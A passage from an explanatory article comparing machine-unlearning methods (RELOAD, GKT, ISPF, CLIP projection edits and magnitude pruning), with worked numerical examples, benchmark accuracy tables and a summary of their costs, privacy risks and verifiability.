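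3. Train the network on the retain set until it stops improving.

Suppose one weight has a full gradient of 0.5 and a retain-set gradient of 0.45. Its forget-set gradient is then 0.05, and the ratio of that to the full gradient is 0.1. A second weight with a full gradient of 0.5 and a retain-set gradient of 0.1 has a ratio of 0.8. RELOAD would reset the first weight before the second. Newatia and colleagues reason that a small gradient means the weight already fits the deleted data well. But a weight unrelated to those data would also have a small gradient, so the rule probably resets some weights needlessly, and the third step has to repair the damage.

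RELOAD worked well on image classifiers. After it was used to remove a random 10% of CIFAR-100's training images, the classifier's accuracy on those images was within 0.3 points of a retrained network's. SalUn and SCRUB, which use the forget set, were 13.1 and 18.9 points away. When the images to forget were 100 from a single class, RELOAD's gap was 3.4 points. RELOAD also did better than gradient ascent alone or fine-tuning alone, so the final training doesn't fully explain its results.

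It was less reliable with language models. When Newatia and colleagues deleted 1% of the invented authors in TOFU, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the result from a retrained model, and general performance improved. When they deleted 5% or 10%, the model forgot the authors but didn't recover its other abilities. They suspect that the sample of retained data, at most 195 examples, was too small for the larger deletions.

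RELOAD has no formal guarantee, and the saved gradient creates a privacy risk. If a company deletes only one photograph, subtraction gives the exact gradient for that photograph. Newatia and colleagues point out that reconstructing images from gradients usually requires knowing how many images contributed, and that it produces mostly unrecognisable pictures. But the company would know how many images it had deleted. The saved gradient is also as large as the model, so it takes a lot of storage.

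### Making the examples from the network

A trained classifier contains enough information to generate crude training images. According to *Jellyfish* (2026), the first unlearning methods that use neither the forget set nor the retain set came from work in 2023, which included gated knowledge transfer (GKT). *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which calls the method generative knowledge transfer, explains why GKT often damages the classes it is supposed to keep.

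GKT trains a new network, the student, to imitate the original, the teacher. A third network turns random numbers into images and is trained to produce ones on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ. A filter discards any image for which the teacher gives the forgotten class a probability of 1% or more. The student trains only on the remaining images, so it never learns to recognise that class.

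The student and teacher continue to disagree about the forgotten class, so the image generator produces more and more examples of it. In one illustration using SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the class to forget was the digit 7, and the share of generated images showing a 7 rose from 10% to 45% with the filter in place. The filter discarded 78% of all the images, including many of other digits, which left the student too little to learn from.

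Zhang and colleagues' method, ISPF, penalises disagreement about the forgotten class instead of rewarding it, and replaces the filter with an edit to the teacher's raw scores. The edit lowers the forgotten class's score to the smallest score and divides the difference equally among the other classes. For example, if the scores are 5, 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is to be forgotten, the new scores are 0, 3.67, 2.67 and 1.67. The probability of the forgotten class falls from 93% to under 2%, and the student can still learn from the image.

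The retrained networks, GKT and ISPF all scored zero on the forgotten class. The difference was in accuracy on the other classes, averaged over every choice of class to forget:

| Method | SVHN, AllCNN | SVHN, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, AllCNN | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on real images | 94.1% | 94.4% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Student with nothing forgotten | 91.4% | 91.7% | 84.9% | 83.3% |
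| GKT | 55.2% | 88.8% | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| ISPF | 92.7% | 91.9% | 86.0% | 83.3% |

ISPF is at least as accurate as a student that learned every class from synthetic images, so its remaining gap to retraining, up to 9 points on CIFAR-10, seems to come from the quality of those images rather than from the forgetting. Better image generation would probably help more than a better way of excluding the class.

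A student that scores zero on the forgotten class may still retain information about it. On CIFAR-10, ISPF's student relearned the class in 28% of the training steps that a retrained network needed with ResNet-18, and in 89% with AllCNN. The student started from random weights, so any leftover information must have come through the teacher's outputs on other images, some of which contained traces of the forgotten class. Neither GKT nor ISPF has a formal guarantee. Both delete whole classes, so they can't remove one person's photographs from a class that should stay.

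### Naming the target without showing it

GKT and ISPF need no images, but the user must still specify which class to forget. With CLIP, a written name may be enough. In *Selective, Controlled and Domain-Agnostic Unlearning in Pretrained CLIP*, Mishra, Nayak and colleagues (2025) combine text prompts with synthetic representations of a class to find and remove the directions it occupies in CLIP's features. They report that the method can remove a class everywhere or only in one style, for example from sketches but not photographs.

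Methods of this kind calculate the edit directly instead of training. A common version, which *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) describes, is a projection:

$$h' = (I - UU^\top)\,h$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent what the model should forget. If $h$ is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Anything else that used the same direction disappears as well. Such an edit is training-free but not necessarily data-free, because finding $U$ often takes examples of the target.

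Magnitude pruning uses neither examples of what to forget nor a name for it. Newatia and colleagues write that "we cannot unlearn from nothing", and they are right about requests to delete something specific. The pruned detector avoids the problem because it doesn't have to remove anything in particular.

### Checking the result

Checking whether unlearning worked also requires data. Comparing the result with a retrained network requires the retain set, and testing how quickly the network relearns the deleted material requires the forget set or similar data. A company that no longer has the data can't run these tests. A formal guarantee can replace them for simple models, but only if the company can trust the constants in the proof.

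A detector is much easier to check, because labelled images show directly whether it separates photographs from generated ones. The table compares the main options, using RELOAD for unlearning without the forget set and ISPF for synthetic images.

| | Forget and retain sets | Forget set only | Retain set and saved gradient | Synthetic images | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over what goes | Single examples, classes or skills | Single examples, but impossible for some models and requests | Single examples or groups | Whole classes | Only how much to remove and where |
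| Damage to the rest | Usually low, higher for similar examples | Low for small random deletions, severe for larger ones | Low for image classifiers, high for larger requests in language models | 5 to 9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Rises with sparsity, often worst for unusual inputs |
| Cost | Some further training | One update, plus estimating the curvature | Storage the size of the model, plus further training | Training a student and an image generator | Almost none |
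| Privacy | Both sets must stay in storage | Only the forget set must stay, until the update | The forget set can go at once, but the gradient may leak information | No stored personal data needed | No stored personal data needed |
| Dependence on examples | High: 60.6% to 72.9% on Chameleon for the trained detector | High: they must resemble the retained data | Needs enough retained examples | Depends on the quality of the synthetic images | None for the cut, some for the settings |
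| Ability to verify the result | Comparison with retraining, or a proof for simple models | A proof for linear models, with a constant nobody can measure | Tests on deleted data are no longer possible | Requires real images of the class | No specific deletion to verify, though detection is easy to test |
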